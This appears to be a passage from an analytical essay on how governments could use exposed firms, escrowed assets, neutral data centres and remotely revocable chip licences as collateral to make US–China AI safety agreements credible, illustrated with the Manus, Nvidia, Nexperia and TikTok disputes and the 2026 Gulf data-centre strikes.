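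Events since April 2025 partly support these critics. Factories temporarily cut output, but the car industry did not shut down, and world magnet supply recovered to record levels. Gholz's argument is weaker for heavy rare earths, which, as Pakistan Today's *Trump, Xi to weigh rare earth truce extension* (2026) explains, only China produces at scale. More than a year after the first controls, American yttrium buyers had not replaced their Chinese supply. How long a chokepoint lasts depends on how fast buyers can replace the product, which may take a few months for one input and more than a decade for another.

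Even a supply that buyers can replace in two years could deter a government from starting a secret training run that needs six months.

### Why leverage is not yet a hostage

A hostage is forfeited only for a stated breach, whereas leverage can be used to press any demand. A licence for a shipment of yttrium could be either, depending on what its owner must do to keep it. If honouring a safety commitment is enough, the licence is a hostage. If the owner must also lower tariffs, buy soybeans and stay quiet about Taiwan, it is leverage, and honouring the safety commitment does much less to protect the licence.

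A small change to the trust game shows how much less. Suppose a government could gain 40 by breaking an AI agreement (T − R) and that the other side would certainly notice and cut off minerals worth 60 (K). The threat works, because 60 is more than 40. Now suppose the other side also uses the minerals to extract tariff cuts that cost the government 25. If it breaks the AI agreement, it loses the minerals, but it can take back the tariff cuts because there is nothing left to protect. The breach now costs only 35, so the government would rather cheat. If D is the cost of all the other demands, the threat deters cheating only if

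K − D > T − R.

Each extra concession that the holder of a chokepoint extracts therefore makes the chokepoint weaker security for the original promise. If meeting the demands would be worse for the government than losing the minerals, it will refuse and lose them whether or not it keeps its promise on AI. This is the arbitrary seizure in the earlier inequality.

The Busan truce fails the test for a hostage in several ways. It covers too many subjects for a loss to be tied to any one of them, and the governments have not said what an "appropriate" level of shipments is. Washington believes China has fallen short on both minerals and farm goods. The Korea Times' *US urged Beijing to implement commitments of Busan trade deal, Treasury says* (2026) reports that Bessent and Greer pressed Vice-Premier He Lifeng to carry out the deal. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends China Tariff Exclusions as Bessent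 Seeks Busan Results* (2026) reports that two days later the United States extended its tariff exclusions for 178 categories of Chinese goods. Washington may have wanted more time to negotiate. It may also have feared that any penalty would bring back the October controls. If so, the mutual threat protected a suspected breach as well as compliance.

The tools for something narrower do exist. The first clause of China's 2024 order on dual-use minerals bans sales to American military users, and the second restricts sales to the United States in general. In November 2026 Beijing suspended the second clause for exactly two months and left the first in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Officials who can suspend a single clause for a fixed period could also use one to link trade narrowly to AI safety.

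Governments would have to be willing to stop using this leverage for other demands, and in 2025 China found that using its minerals that way worked well. A promise to stop would need its own security, perhaps some American chip access that China would keep only while it honoured the arrangement. Farrell sees a practical obstacle on the American side, because the Trump administration removed more than half the staff of the National Security Council, which used to coordinate such decisions. He expects the administration's responses to swing between fierce threats and retreat, which would raise the risk of arbitrary seizure.

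## What happened to firms caught between two governments

A company usually can't respond with controls of its own, as a government can when it loses its supply of rare earths. Its bargaining position also often weakens once it has invested. The Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described this second problem in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and it became known as the "obsolescing bargain".

### How a firm loses its bargaining power

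Before a mining company builds a mine, it can choose among several countries, so a government that wants the investment offers low taxes and few conditions. Once the mine is open, the company can't move it, so the government can raise taxes, demand a share of the business or nationalise the mine.

Suppose a mine costs 100 to build and its equipment could be resold for 20. The company builds only if it expects to earn at least 100. Once the mine exists, the company will keep running it as long as it expects to earn more than 20, so the host government can take up to 80 without driving it away. Because the company can't recover that 80 by leaving, the sunk cost raises both the mine's value as a hostage, K, and the risk of arbitrary seizure, s, in which the government takes the money even though nobody has broken a promise.

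Technology companies may keep their bargaining power longer than mining companies do. In *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries*, Stephen Kobrin (1987) studied 563 foreign subsidiaries of American manufacturers and did not find the steady loss of power that mining companies suffer. Where technology kept changing, the host country still needed the parent company for new designs, which it could not get by seizing a factory.

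Vernon's argument is mainly about the host state. The home state matters too, and Norris's *Chinese Economic Statecraft* (2016) examines when a state can direct its own firms. He expects more control when:

- the firm's goals already match the state's;
- government agencies agree with each other;
- only a few firms are involved;
- the firm reports directly to officials;
- officials have enough staff and knowledge to supervise it.

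A home state with this much control could make its developers keep a safety promise, but it could also order them out of a foreign market, removing the exposure that was meant to make the promise credible.

### Manus and Meta

Manus is an AI agent that uses other companies' models to carry out tasks such as coding and market research. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China but closed its offices there in July 2025 and moved to Singapore. The move got around American limits on investing in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad, according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026). In December, Meta announced that it was buying the company for about $2 billion and that no Chinese owners would remain.

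China began a review in January 2026. In March its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, reportedly summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them not to leave the country, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter. If the Financial Times is right, the founders themselves served as hostages.

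On 27 April the commission prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. It gave no reasons. The order came less than a month before Trump's visit to Beijing, as the Associated Press noted in OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta maintained that the purchase was legal, but by early June it had cut Manus's staff off from its internal data, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026).

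Manus's early investors, including Tencent, planned to buy it back from Meta for $2 billion, according to *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026). By September Manus was independent again under its founders, according to *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (TechNode, 2026). The next month it returned to the Chinese market with what *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) describes as a fresh start.

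Beijing had made Meta, an American company, give up a Singaporean one. It could do this because it had power over the Singaporean company's founders, and perhaps because Chinese exporters spend about $18 billion a year on advertising with Meta. There is no public evidence that officials threatened that spending. If the investors paid the planned price, Meta got its money back and lost mainly time and technology.

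Trump's visit in May did not save the deal. We can infer little from this about how much Washington cares about Meta, because American officials had their own doubts about Manus. In 2025 the US Treasury had asked questions about an American venture firm's investment in the company.

### Nvidia in China

Both the American and Chinese governments could restrict Nvidia's sales in China, and the American government did so first. In October 2022 Washington barred Nvidia's best AI chips from China. Nvidia designed weaker versions for Chinese customers, and a year later Washington barred those too. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, which Washington blocked in April 2025. The company took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for unsold inventory, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter.

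Washington relented in July and in August asked for 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China. Trump said he had wanted 20 percent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had talked him down. By then Chinese officials were discouraging purchases. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Few sales followed.

In December 2025 Trump offered to allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to China, this time for a 25 percent charge. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that the charge was collected as a tariff on chips that entered the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. The chips were probably routed this way because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

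Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing limited imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese officials began allowing the chips in case by case in the summer of 2026, but required companies to keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people who spoke to Reuters in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

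On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the latest quarter. She said it was no longer shipping them but did not say why. The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, since it works out to only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of an H200's price. Nvidia may not have counted many of those chips as sold yet, or Reuters' sources may have overstated the number.

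### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes the cheap chips that operate headlights, airbags and brakes. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. The Netherlands therefore had jurisdiction over Wingtech's most important asset, while China had jurisdiction over the Dongguan plant that handled about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments. Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary gave that figure in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

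On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked an emergency supply law for the first time since 1952, giving himself the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) accuses Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly moving money, technology and production assets to a foreign entity. In a separate case brought by other Nexperia directors, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and placed almost all the Nexperia shares owned by Wingtech, a company he founded, under a trustee.

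The day before the Dutch order, the United States announced a rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. The rule covered Nexperia because its owner, Wingtech, was on the blacklist. The Dutch government was trying to get Nexperia an exemption.

China responded by restricting exports of Nexperia's finished chips, and carmakers around the world ran short, as Euronews (2025) reported. At Busan, China promised the United States it would let the exports resume. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November and called China's steps "a show of goodwill".

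The court's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation of Nexperia's management and found that the split between the Chinese operations and the rest of the company had severely disrupted production, according to Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*. Wingtech sued in Dongguan, where a court froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others over an alleged rival supply chain, according to Li (2026), *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*.

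On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia and let officials look for new investors. Wingtech puts the maximum fines at €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China. Wingtech's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 fell 93 percent from a year earlier. Accounting probably explains part of the fall, since a company normally stops counting a subsidiary's sales when it loses control of it.

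### TikTok in the United States

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, stood to lose about 170 million American users. Trump tried to force a sale in 2020, and China responded by requiring permission to export recommendation algorithms like TikTok's. American courts blocked Trump's attempt to ban the app. In April 2024, Congress passed a law banning the app unless ByteDance sold its American business by 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline.

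The app went offline for less than a day. Trump then took office and repeatedly postponed enforcement. A deal was close in April 2025, but China withheld approval after he announced new tariffs. Trump said Beijing would have approved it in 15 minutes if he had cut them slightly.

The two governments agreed on a framework in September 2025, and the deal closed in January 2026. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of a new American company, which would retrain the algorithm on American users' data. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, took 15 percent each. ByteDance lost control of the app's data and software but kept some of the income, because it held on to the American advertising and online shopping businesses.

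Beijing prolonged the uncertainty for ByteDance. It opposed a forced sale for years, even when the alternative was a ban, and used its power to approve the sale as leverage over tariffs. ByteDance may not have wanted to sell either, so we can't assume that China imposed all of the delay on the company against its will.

### How much weight governments gave the losses

These cases help estimate a, the weight a government gives to its firm's loss, which is the least certain number in the hostage inequality. If a government accepts a loss L to its firm in return for a benefit B, then B must be worth more to it than a·L, so a must be less than B/L. Washington's decision in April 2025 to stop H20 sales cost Nvidia about $8 billion of sales in one quarter. If officials valued keeping those chips out of China at $2 billion, a was below 0.25. If they valued it at $8 billion, a could have been almost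 1.

Since nobody knows B, each case gives only a rough idea of a.

| Choice | Who lost | What it suggests about the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and relented in July | Nvidia | Low in April; unclear in July, when Washington also wanted rare earths |
| Beijing held back the H200 in 2026 | Chinese AI developers | Low compared with self-reliance in chips |
| Beijing promised to release Nexperia's chips before Wingtech regained control | Wingtech | Low compared with the truce with Washington |
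| The Hague suspended its order | European carmakers, had it not done so | High, but for Nexperia's customers |
| Beijing opposed a sale of TikTok for years | ByteDance | Low compared with keeping its algorithm and a bargaining position |

Governments have accepted large losses to their own leading firms when they thought technology or security was at stake. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, Chinese regulators removed its app from stores. Didi later left the New York exchange and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion.

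The Dutch decision shows that harm to other industries can make a government give way. Nexperia's chips cost very little, but a carmaker can't finish a car without them, so the loss that mattered to European governments was far larger than Nexperia's own. The value of a could be well above 1 in such a case. A small supplier on which other industries depend may be a stronger hostage than a famous company with larger sales. But the Dutch government was giving up its own intervention in a company, which was much easier than giving up a lead in AI would be.

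The American charge on H200 sales gives the Treasury a direct interest in Nvidia's Chinese business. At the full 25 percent, $2.4 billion of quarterly sales would bring in $600 million. If Nvidia earns 50 cents of profit on each dollar of those sales, then each dollar of lost sales takes 25 cents from the Treasury, half of what Nvidia loses. That alone puts the weight a at 0.5, the value in the earlier example. But $600 million a quarter is trivial for the American government, so a higher weight helps little when the hostage is this small.

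All four cases are public quarrels, so they probably make governments look less concerned about their firms than they are. When officials avoid a dispute because they fear for a company's factory, the public may never hear about it. The cases support a value of *a* well below 1 when only one firm suffers, but they can't show whether it is closer to a half or a tenth.

### What lobbying achieved

A company's loss is more likely to change policy if the company can persuade officials to care about it. Nvidia had better access to officials than almost any other firm. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club in April 2025, and NPR reported that the administration had dropped its plan to restrict exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Days later, Nvidia disclosed that the government would restrict them after all. Huang met Trump again in July, and within a week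 Nvidia announced that the government would let sales resume.

Other explanations fit the July decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked it to the agreement on rare earth magnets, which American factories needed. Some officials argued that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia made the same argument, so the influence of its losses is hard to separate from that of its argument.

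Evidence from the following months is a little clearer. Nvidia opposed a bill that would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers first, and Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. Reuters reports that the United States eased its rules on the H200 in January after months of lobbying by Huang. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, later pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

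Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained under export controls, and Beijing could still refuse the chips that Washington allowed. Much of the company's influence also depended on the relationship between its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the president. After Huang resigned in November 2026, a Chinese official would have to reassess how much Washington cared about Nvidia.

ByteDance had little influence in Washington through its own government, but it had American investors and users. In March 2024 Trump publicly opposed banning TikTok, shortly after meeting Jeff Yass, a Republican donor whose investment firm owned part of ByteDance. Trump said they had not discussed the app. Congress passed the law anyway, but Trump's change of mind mattered once he became responsible for enforcing it.

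Nvidia lobbied its home state, and success would raise a, the weight on its losses. ByteDance and its investors instead lobbied the host state, where success lowers q, the chance that the holder carries out its threat. A firm with many friends in the host country may therefore be a poor hostage, because they will oppose the penalty even after a real breach.

Lobbying could also work against a safety agreement. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter in which it sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China. If an agreement slowed AI development enough to cut its other data-centre sales by 2.3 percent, Nvidia would lose as much revenue as if China refused every Hopper chip, and would have no commercial reason to defend the agreement.

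That comparison may understate what Nvidia has at stake in China. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a less powerful chip, worth over $35 billion in total at list price. If Nvidia delivered them all within a year, the sales would make up about 8 percent of its revenue at the current pace. A threat to those sales would give Nvidia a stronger reason to want Washington to keep its word, though a severe slowdown could still cost it more.

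### Whether any of this secured a promise

In most of these cases a government used a firm's exposure to demand something new. The United States wanted ByteDance to give up TikTok and wanted a share of Nvidia's Chinese revenue. China wanted Manus back, and it used its approval of the TikTok sale to press for lower tariffs. None of the firms could have protected itself by pointing to a safety rule that its home government had kept.

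Nexperia comes closest to an exchange of hostages. Karremans suspended his order but did not withdraw it, and Nexperia still had to tell him about transfers of production resources and knowledge between its sites, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff explains. He could have reinstated the order if China had stopped the exports again, and China could have withheld permits if he had done so. Each side therefore had something to lose by breaking the arrangement, and each could see whether the other was complying.

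This was easier than an AI agreement would be, for three reasons. Carmakers would notice missing chips within weeks, so a breach was hard to hide. Each side could reverse a penalty soon after the other gave way. And both governments had little to gain by breaking the arrangement, whereas the winner of an AI race might gain a lasting advantage.

The arrangement also depended on people who were not part of it. The minister could suspend his own order but could not tell an independent court to return Wingtech's shares. From Beijing's point of view, a Chinese company was still being punished after China had let the exports resume. Even if two governments carefully designed a hostage for AI, a court, a legislature or an angry shareholder could still take it for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

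The reported restrictions on Manus's founders are even less like a guarantee. Restricting the founders may have helped Beijing undo a purchase, but the founders had no power over American AI policy. Such restrictions also discourage other founders from travelling to China, so they become less useful each time a government uses them.

### How firms remove the hostage

Companies that see cases like these can leave, move their legal home or split up. Manus tried moving, which critics call "Singapore-washing". The move failed because the company relocated while its founders still had ties to China. Other Chinese founders may conclude that they should leave earlier, before they have technology that Beijing wants to keep, or never try to sell to an American company. Either choice would give the two governments less leverage over them.

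Some companies have gone further and split. HSG, one of the investors in the Manus buyback, was the Chinese arm of the American venture firm Sequoia Capital until the two announced their separation in 2023. TikTok's new structure separates American data and software from ByteDance. Nexperia has been splitting without an agreement. Its Chinese subsidiary has found other sources of wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips, while the rest of the company is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

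According to Wingtech, the officials running Nexperia proposed making the split permanent. Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies, and outside investors would take control of the rest. The officials deny that they are trying to divide the company, and Wingtech rejects the idea as expropriation. A permanent split would leave the Dutch government with less Chinese property to threaten and give China less power over Nexperia's customers.

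A company can remove much of its exposure without selling any assets. Nvidia's latest sales forecast includes no sales of licensed Hopper chips to China, so Beijing would have to offer Nvidia access to that market before it could threaten to withdraw it.

This response makes sense for the firm even if it harms both governments. A firm with 250 at stake and a 20 percent risk of arbitrary seizure, as in the earlier example, would expect to lose 50 even if its government never cheated. Splitting in two at a cost of 30 would leave its shareholders better off, but the firm's exposure would no longer secure the promise.

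## Proposals to create collateral on purpose

Firms can withdraw their foreign exposure when they choose, and no agreement defines which breaches would forfeit it. Two governments could instead post collateral, agreeing in advance how much each puts at risk, who holds it and what would forfeit it.

They could also choose whose property to put at risk. A government that posts its own money or chips bears the loss itself, so *a*, the weight it gives to the loss, is close to 1. In the earlier example, a government that could gain 40 by cheating had to post a hostage worth more than 200, partly because it counted only half of a firm's loss. Suppose instead that *a* is 1, the holder punishes 95 percent of the breaches it detects, the risk of arbitrary seizure is 5 percent, and the chance of detection is still one half. A hostage worth 89 would then be enough, and the government would be willing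 to post one worth up to 600.

The United States and Iran used an arrangement of this kind in January 1981. Iran was holding 52 Americans, and Washington had frozen Iranian assets. It moved nearly $8 billion of them into an account at the Bank of England, with Algeria's central bank as the neutral agent. Once Algeria certified that the Americans had left Iran, the bank released the money, much of it to pay Iran's debts. Neither government had to trust the other to act first. But the exchange took only hours once the money was in place, and an AI agreement would have to last for years.

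### Four kinds of cost

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten its rivals' survival if it developed powerful AI well before anyone else. The promise, which is not a safety commitment, would hold even if AI gave the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the power to get its way in every field indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that feared one might start a war to prevent it.

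They compare four kinds of cost that a state can take on to support a promise.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | What happens if it keeps its promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It never pays | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if it broke it |
| Sunk cost | At once | It has still paid | Mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | Later, often in a steady stream | It still pays | Maintaining a military base abroad |
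| Reducible cost | At once | It gets the payment back | Assets left with a third party |

Sunk and installment costs don't help Washington reassure a rival here, because an aggressive government would accept higher costs than a peaceful one. Suppose either kind of government would lose 20 in a preventive war, and an aggressive one expects to gain 100 by dominating its rival later. A peaceful government would accept costs of up to 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would accept up to 120, because it would also gain the chance to dominate.

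Tying hands and reducible costs work better because the state loses more if it breaks its promise. Patell and Guest doubt that reputation would be enough. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries could do little to a state that had become so powerful. With a deposit, the state would instead risk a material loss. In their model, the state keeps its promise if the deposit is worth at least as much as the gain from domination. Even an aggressive government would then keep its word, so the rival wouldn't need to know whether the government was aggressive.

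Collateral would secure a safety agreement more easily than a promise not to attack a rival in one respect. A state that breaks a limit on training has not yet built the model it wants, so the holder of its collateral can still punish it while the two are roughly equal in power. But a forbidden training run is less likely to be detected than an attack. China would also have to post collateral, and Patell and Guest leave agreements between several countries to future research.

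### Problems with holding a deposit

Their main example of a reducible cost is escrow, in which an independent third party holds assets and returns them only if the owner keeps its promise. One difficulty is deciding when to return the assets, because if the return date is fixed, the owner can wait until then and cheat after getting them back.

Patell and Guest suggest using collateral that the owner never needs back. The United States could place many AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely to train and run models. The chips could stay there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Another option is to return the collateral a set time after AI reaches an agreed level of ability. Rivals could use that time to negotiate or catch up.

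Training models in distant data centers is practical. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that training depends much less on location than answering users' questions does. Some Chinese developers already train this way, using chips rented from American operators in third countries. Politics is a bigger obstacle, since Washington would have to reverse its export controls to keep its best chips in China as a deposit.

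The owner and the holder must also agree on a deposit large enough to deter cheating but small enough to win political approval. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi is a $30 billion project (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Even with the favourable numbers above, a deposit of that size would deter only breaches worth less than about $13.5 billion. Amazon alone planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). If that spending indicates how much governments value a lead in AI, one campus is far too small a deposit.

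The third difficulty is that the owner might take the deposit back by force, especially if advanced AI has made the owner much stronger. Patell and Guest partly answer this by suggesting that the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed a breach. The owner would then have to attack its rival and the deposit at the same time, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. This assumes the holder is willing to act, but a small neutral country might hesitate to destroy a great power's property even after a clear breach.

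An automatic penalty would remove that hesitation. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that cuts the power to a state's important military data centres when sensors detect that the state has launched a first strike. They find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any participant could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany started that process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so even this automatic penalty depended on governments to enforce it.

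A penalty built into machines would avoid that problem but make false alarms more dangerous. A rival that forged evidence of a breach could destroy an honest government's assets. If officials could stop the penalty, a guilty government could pressure them to do so.

### When AI changes the stakes or the government

Patell and Guest warn that a deposit also faces the power shift problem, because a sum that looks large today could seem trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger.

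If better AI raised the gain from cheating tenfold, from 40 to 400, the hostage in the earlier example would have to be worth more than 2,000 instead of 200. A deposit of 250, which was enough at the start, would deter only gains below 50. Better design lowers these figures, but the purpose-built hostage would still have to grow tenfold, from 89 to 886, and the government would still accept no more than 600.

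That limit could rise too, because it depends on how much the government gains from the agreement, which was 30 in the example. If AI became so dangerous that the agreement was worth 300 to the government, it would accept a deposit of up to 6,000. The power shift therefore makes an agreement impossible only if the temptation to cheat grows much faster than the fear of an uncontrolled race.

Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The 1981 deal between the United States and Iran set aside $1 billion for American claims against Iran and required Iran to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. A tribunal ruled in 2000 that Iran had not met this requirement. A state that expects AI to make it dominant would have even less reason to keep adding to its deposit.

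Chips might partly solve the problem, because computing power should become more valuable as the AI that runs on it does. But a chip loses value when better ones appear, so the owner would have to keep replacing its chips abroad with new ones. It could weaken its promise by failing to replace them.

Patell and Guest's type shift problem is that a state's "type", meaning how much it would want to exploit its advantage, can change with an election or as officials get used to greater power. A rival may believe that today's leaders are sincere and still fear their successors. If the rival would lose 100 from being dominated and 20 from a preventive war, it does better to attack once it sees more than a 20 percent chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive and exploit its lead.

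A hostage large enough to deter even an aggressive government can still bind the new one, so the two sides would have to size it for the worst government that either might plausibly have. A new government may also care less about the deposit. If the gain from cheating rises tenfold and the weight *a* falls by half, the hostage in the earlier example must grow twentyfold, from 200 to 4,000.

### Neutral data centres

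*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) proposes data centres controlled by a neutral country or an international institution. Two rival governments would inspect and monitor each centre, and nothing would go in or out without the consent of both. The main purpose would be to check, without exposing the secrets of AI systems, whether those systems follow an agreement. A larger version could also train and run models, and would then serve as collateral, because a government that left the agreement would lose the chips it kept there.

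Harack and colleagues suggest that the governments move their computing power to neutral territory gradually, in matching steps. Suppose each moves 5 percent of its chips at a time and waits for the other to do the same. After four rounds, each has 20 percent at risk, but neither has ever had more than 5 percent more at stake than the other. A government that withdrew early would also do little damage. However, the first few rounds provide very little collateral, and a government that expects a breakthrough soon could leave before it had much to lose.

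A data centre is normally a poor hostage because whoever seizes it can use it. Harack and colleagues point out that builders could install mechanisms that stop seized hardware from working, and that each government might keep the right to wipe or even destroy any data storage device in the building. The host could then deprive the owner of its chips but would gain little from taking them, as with the eldest son in Friedman's rice sale.

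No design fully removes the host country's physical power over the site. Harack and colleagues compare such a site to an embassy, which the host could still storm despite its foreign guards. They say construction could start immediately, but know of no public solution to the main security problems. Few institutions, if any, can withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states.

### Licences that a rival can refuse to renew

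A government could also put chips at risk without moving them. Each chip would need a regularly renewed digital licence to keep working. Harack and colleagues describe three ways to control the licences. If the chips' owner controls the licences, its rival can watch the chips but can't switch them off, so the owner can leave the agreement with all its hardware. If the rival controls the licences, it can disable the chips by refusing to renew, even inside the owner's country. Several parties could also share control by voting.

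Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a version in which each side can disable much of the other's computing power. They don't expect either side to use this ability regularly, but they expect it to help the country that is behind negotiate, for example by pressing the leader to slow down or share its technology. That would make it leverage rather than a hostage, unless the terms allowed its use only after a stated breach.

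Voting could make arbitrary refusals less likely. Suppose five outside governments vote each year on renewing a country's licences. Each has an 80 percent chance of voting to refuse after a breach, and a 10 percent chance of voting to refuse for some other reason if the country has kept its promise. The example uses invented numbers and assumes that the governments vote independently.

| Refusals needed to stop the chips | Chance the chips stop after a breach | Chance they stop although the country kept its promise |
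|---|---|---|
| Any one | Almost 100% | 41% |
| At least three | 94% | 0.9% |
| All five | 33% | Almost zero |

A majority vote does best because one hostile government can't easily abuse it and one friendly government can't easily block it. In practice, allies would often vote together, which would make the results less reliable. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, which protects owners against abuse. But if the owner is one of those states, it can license its own chips, so they can't serve as a hostage.

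A country could also prepare to escape the restrictions on its chips. Aarne and Petrie note that any state able to make its own chips could gradually go back to making unrestricted ones. They also warn that a state might secretly learn to break the restrictions built into its chips. When it did break them, its honest rival might take longer to unlock its own chips and so fall behind. Licences carry the same risk, so a badly protected system could leave the honest side worse off than having no system.

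The designs differ in who could take or disable what.

| Design | Who could take or disable it | Could that party use it? | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in escrow | The third party that holds it | Yes, unless the terms prevent it | The United States and Iran in 1981, but nobody for AI |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | The host country | Yes, unless a lock disables them | Companies do this commercially, but not as security for a promise |
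| Neutral data centre | The host country by force; either government could wipe its memory | Yes, unless a lock disables it | No |
| Licences the owner controls | Nobody but the owner | No | No |
| Licences the rival controls | The rival, wherever the chips are | No | No |
| Licences several countries vote on | Enough of the voting countries | No | No |
| Automatic penalty | A mechanism, without a fresh decision | No | UN sanctions on Iran in 2025, but nobody for AI |

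### What the Gulf strikes show about chips abroad

On 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly and that another landed near the third, in Bahrain. The sites' guards, fences and cameras were there to stop intruders, not drones or missiles. Small Wars Journal reports that banking, payment and ride-hailing services in the Gulf were disrupted for more than a day.

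Haranas reports that Amazon's Bahrain region was still effectively offline six months after the damage, and that the company could not recover data stored only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or other copies. A developer with chips abroad could similarly keep copies of its models at home, so it would lose only the hardware.

If a government had posted these sites as collateral, the strikes would have been a form of arbitrary seizure, because neither the owner nor the host had any say in them. A site with a 5 percent chance of being destroyed each year has about a 23 percent chance of being destroyed over five years, which is roughly the level at which no hostage worked in the earlier example. The two governments could reduce the problem by agreeing to share the cost of replacing chips that an outsider destroys.

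Iran also tried to use a data centre to influence American policy. On 3 April, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, an officer in Iran's Revolutionary Guard, threatened to destroy the Stargate campus. According to Small Wars Journal, he said the attack would come if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants. The Next Web (2026) reports that the Guard had named 18 American technology companies as legitimate military targets a few days before the threat. Iran treated the campus much like a hostage, though nobody had offered it as one. If Washington kept collateral there for an agreement with China, any hostile state with drones in range could threaten the same property for its own purposes.

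The work done at a site affects how likely it is to become a target. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* reports that the Amazon infrastructure that served Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for American operations. Keeping military work out of a collateral site, and letting inspectors confirm this, would give outsiders less reason to attack it. But without military work, the site might be less valuable to the government that is supposed to fear losing it.

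The Emirates is quietly revising its 5-gigawatt AI project in response to the Iranian strikes, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, reports that the country will build a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of one campus of ten square miles. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that the strikes failed to end the region's ambitions, and the revised project supports his argument. But spreading chips across many sites conflicts with Harack and colleagues' preference for a few large neutral centres, which are cheaper to monitor. Dispersing the chips to protect the collateral from drones may therefore make the agreement harder to verify.

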